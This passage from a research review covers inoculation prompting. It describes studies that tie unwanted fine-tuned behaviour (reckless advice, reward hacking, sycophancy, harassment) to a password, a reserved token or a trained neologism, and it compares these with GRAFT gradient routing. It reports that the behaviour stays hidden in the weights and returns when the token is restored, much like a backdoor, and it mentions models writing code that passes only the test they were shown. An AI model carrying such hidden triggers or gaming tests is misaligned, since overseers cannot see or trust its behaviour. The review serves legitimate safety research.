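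Ordinary words also increased misalignment without the token. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on familiar questions and from 17% to 37% on others. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. Before the risky fine-tuning, the same prompts had almost no effect. The documents gave the token a meaning that ordinary words also express, and the model apparently linked the bad advice to that meaning as well as to the token.

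The results depended heavily on the number of documents and the model. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, with more documents, the examples of bad behaviour may stand out more than the condition attached to them. The method did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters, and in one with 550 billion it helped only on unfamiliar subjects. Documents about harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment, but by less. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having any distinctive context during fine-tuning.

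### An unused vocabulary entry as a password

Some vocabularies contain reserved tokens that no text uses. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot with one of Llama 3.1's reserved tokens.

The pilot extends the paper's main method, stratified inoculation, which relies on a few clean examples that show a wanted trait without the unwanted one. These examples make up 5% of the data, but the developer repeats them until they make up 25% of the training and pairs them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples get the English inoculation prompt. Across six set-ups, this method reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did and kept more of the wanted one.

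To add a password, they extended the English prompt with a clause saying that the prompt applies only when a certain token is present. Some clean examples had the same prompt with a wrong password or no password. In the main experiments, the password was a rare string that the tokenizer stores as one token. In the pilot, it was the reserved entry. For that, they used a modified copy of the model in which the entry had a nonzero input embedding, and kept that embedding fixed during training.

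The pilot used a harmless trait, writing poetically, as the unwanted behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 74.4 with the full prompt and the reserved token, and 17.3 with the same prompt and no password. Wrong passwords gave scores between 9.3 and 13.4. The token with an ordinary assistant prompt gave 20.0, so it had little effect without the instruction. The rare string had done about as well in the same set-up, scoring 70.2 with the right password and at most 15.7 with the others.

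Since the reserved token's embedding never changed, the model must have learned the link in its other weights. An unused entry can apparently work as a switch even if its embedding is never trained. But the pilot covered only one trait, one model and one training run, and it doesn't show that the switch would work for dangerous knowledge.

### Neologism inoculation prompting

Africa and Holmes used a neologism as the inoculation label. Their method has three steps.

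1. They add a token with an input row and an output row, both copied from the word "thing". They train only these two rows, on about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without.
2. They freeze the two rows and fine-tune the model with LoRA on 5,000 examples. Half of the examples show both the unwanted and the wanted trait, and the new token is their entire system prompt. The other half show only the wanted trait, under varied ordinary prompts.
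3. They delete the token's rows and deploy the model. Whatever a user types now splits into the tokens of the original vocabulary.

In the first step, most of the exercises require the model to name the trait, say whether an answer contains it, or decide which of two answers contains more of it. In trials on smaller models, simply asking for answers that contain the trait, as in earlier work on neologisms, failed in 11 of 12 cases.

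They tested the method on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. In the main experiment, the unwanted trait was dangerous advice about extreme sports and the wanted one was historical background. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions when a user typed the English label or something close to it, and how often their sports answers kept the historical background.

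| Method | Misaligned with typed label, Qwen / Gemma / OLMo, % | Wanted trait kept, Qwen / Gemma / OLMo, % |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9 | 19.3 / 14.3 / 25.8 |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 48.5 |
| Stratified, with more clean examples | 27.9 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 96.7 / 85.8 / 58.7 |
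| Stratified, with an ordinary password | 4.0 / 4.6 / 2.8 | 97.0 / 65.5 / 44.0 |
| Neologism inoculation | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 |

On Qwen, the rate of misaligned answers was 32.1% with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the neologism. The version with the same number of clean examples, which is the fairest comparison, had a rate of 27.9%. Without any label, the two methods left similar amounts of dangerous advice.

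### What the new token contributes

Africa and Holmes tested whether the token needs a trained meaning by repeating the second and third steps with an untrained copy of "thing". They also trained the English label on the same pairs of answers, using a small set of added weights. The table gives averages over the sports and finance tasks in all three models. Danger without a label is scored from 0 to 1.

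| Label | Danger without a label | Misaligned with typed English label, % |
|---|---|---|
| English, untrained | 0.126 | 17.9 |
| English, trained on the pairs | 0.123 | 25.7 |
| New token, untrained | 0.152 | 2.0 |
| New token, trained on the pairs | 0.129 | 1.8 |

Replacing the English label with a new token accounts for almost all of the drop in the last column, whether or not the token has a trained meaning. Training the token mainly helps by lowering the danger when no label is present, though the difference was clear in only three of the six cases, and by stopping existing words from standing in for the token. With the untrained copy, a user of the Qwen model could type "thing" and get a danger score 0.47 above the original model's, almost as high as with the token itself. Typing "thing" restored none of the danger when the token was trained.

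The new token gives the developer more control than the English phrase, apparently because users cannot type it. A dedicated token for an ordinary name would not have that advantage, because anyone can type the name.

The effect depends on more than the token's embedding, because the model's other weights learn to treat the token differently. Africa and Holmes compared the model's internal state under the label with its state under about 1,040 typed prompts. After fine-tuning, the label's state was far from all of them in every sports and finance run. In OLMo, the label's state was no more isolated than those of typed prompts before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was the most isolated of the three models, even though the token's input embedding had stayed close to that of "thing" (cosine similarity 0.77).

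Stronger tests nevertheless recovered part of the unwanted behaviour on some of the models.

### Failures and costs

The method worked less evenly on other traits. It succeeded with reward hacking, where a model exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task well. Qwen gave misaligned answers to the typed label 1.6% of the time, compared with 14.7% under stratified inoculation. For code that passes only the test the model was shown, the method helped on Qwen and OLMo but barely on Gemma, which already wrote such code almost every time someone asked for it.

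The reserved token failed on sycophancy. Without any label, the Qwen model agreed with a user's wrong answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% after stratified inoculation and 29.8% with no inoculation. The model had learned the token's meaning well, and the token's internal state was as isolated as in the successful cases. But the model had also become more sycophantic by default, which withholding a token cannot prevent.

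Harassment failed differently because the English label was itself a request for a mean reply, and even the original Qwen and OLMo models mostly produced one. When a user typed the label, Qwen scored 50 out of 100 for harassment after neologism inoculation, twice its score after stratified inoculation.

OLMo also lost some of the wanted behaviour. In medical answers, it kept the historical background 14.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% after stratified inoculation. In financial answers, the figures were 26.5% and 47.2%. The untrained copy of "thing" did not cause this loss, so Africa and Holmes attribute it to the trained token. OLMo had apparently learned to associate part of the wanted trait with the token, along with the unwanted one. Doubling the number of clean examples recovered little of the wanted trait in the financial answers.

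The result can also depend on which token is used. With four tokens trained in the same way for the coding task, between 4% and 14% of Qwen's solutions still passed only the known test. Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick a good token in advance.

### Hidden behaviour and deleted parameters

Deleting the token's rows leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model. When Africa and Holmes put the rows back, the danger score rose to between 0.52 and 0.55 above the original model's. With the label present, the logarithm of the ratio of reckless to safe answer probabilities for the same questions rose by 32 to 72, a very strong shift towards the reckless answer. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour behind an input that users cannot reach.

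Hiding knowledge can be useful, for example when a provider wants trusted security researchers to have knowledge that other users should not get. Lee and colleagues' marker would allow this. But neither method protects a model whose weights are public, and neither would satisfy a request to erase someone's private data. None of these studies tried to erase the labelled material afterwards, so it is unknown whether a label used in training makes later erasure easier.

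Gradient routing is designed to delete the behaviour. Africa and Holmes compared their method with a version of it called GRAFT, which adds two small sets of weights to every layer. During fine-tuning, harmful examples update only the "forget" set, while clean examples update both. The developer then deletes the "forget" set. In Qwen, the danger score for sports advice was 0.87 with that set in place and 0.09 without it, so the behaviour depended on the deleted weights.

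The table compares the danger that remained without any label and the share of answers that kept the historical background.

| Model and task | Danger, GRAFT | Danger, neologism | Wanted trait, GRAFT, % | Wanted trait, neologism, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 0.084 | 0.119 | 89.2 | 98.5 |
| Gemma, sports | 0.079 | 0.120 | 12.7 | 89.2 |
| OLMo, sports | 0.112 | 0.216 | 75.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, finance | 0.072 | 0.092 | 84.8 | 98.5 |
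| Gemma, finance | 0.083 | 0.089 | 7.8 | 75.3 |
| OLMo, finance | 0.081 | 0.137 | 94.2 | 26.5 |

GRAFT left less of the unwanted trait in all six cases, and in 11 of 12 when Africa and Holmes included medical advice and aesthetic preferences. It also largely prevented harassment on Qwen and OLMo, where the neologism had failed. But it lost some of the wanted trait on Qwen and nearly all of it on Gemma, because the harmful examples taught both traits and their updates went into the deleted weights. On OLMo, GRAFT left less of the unwanted trait and kept more of the wanted one.

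GRAFT was also harder to train. Every run on Gemma broke down at the original learning rate, and even after tuning, GRAFT failed on 3 of the 11 model and task combinations outside the main experiments. The comparison did not test GRAFT in the situation it was built for, in which the developer fails to flag some of the harmful examples.

As with the removable units for added facts, deleting the "forget" weights leaves in place whatever the model learned in pretraining. Africa and Holmes tested the deletion only with prompts, so it is unclear how quickly retraining would bring back the deleted behaviour.
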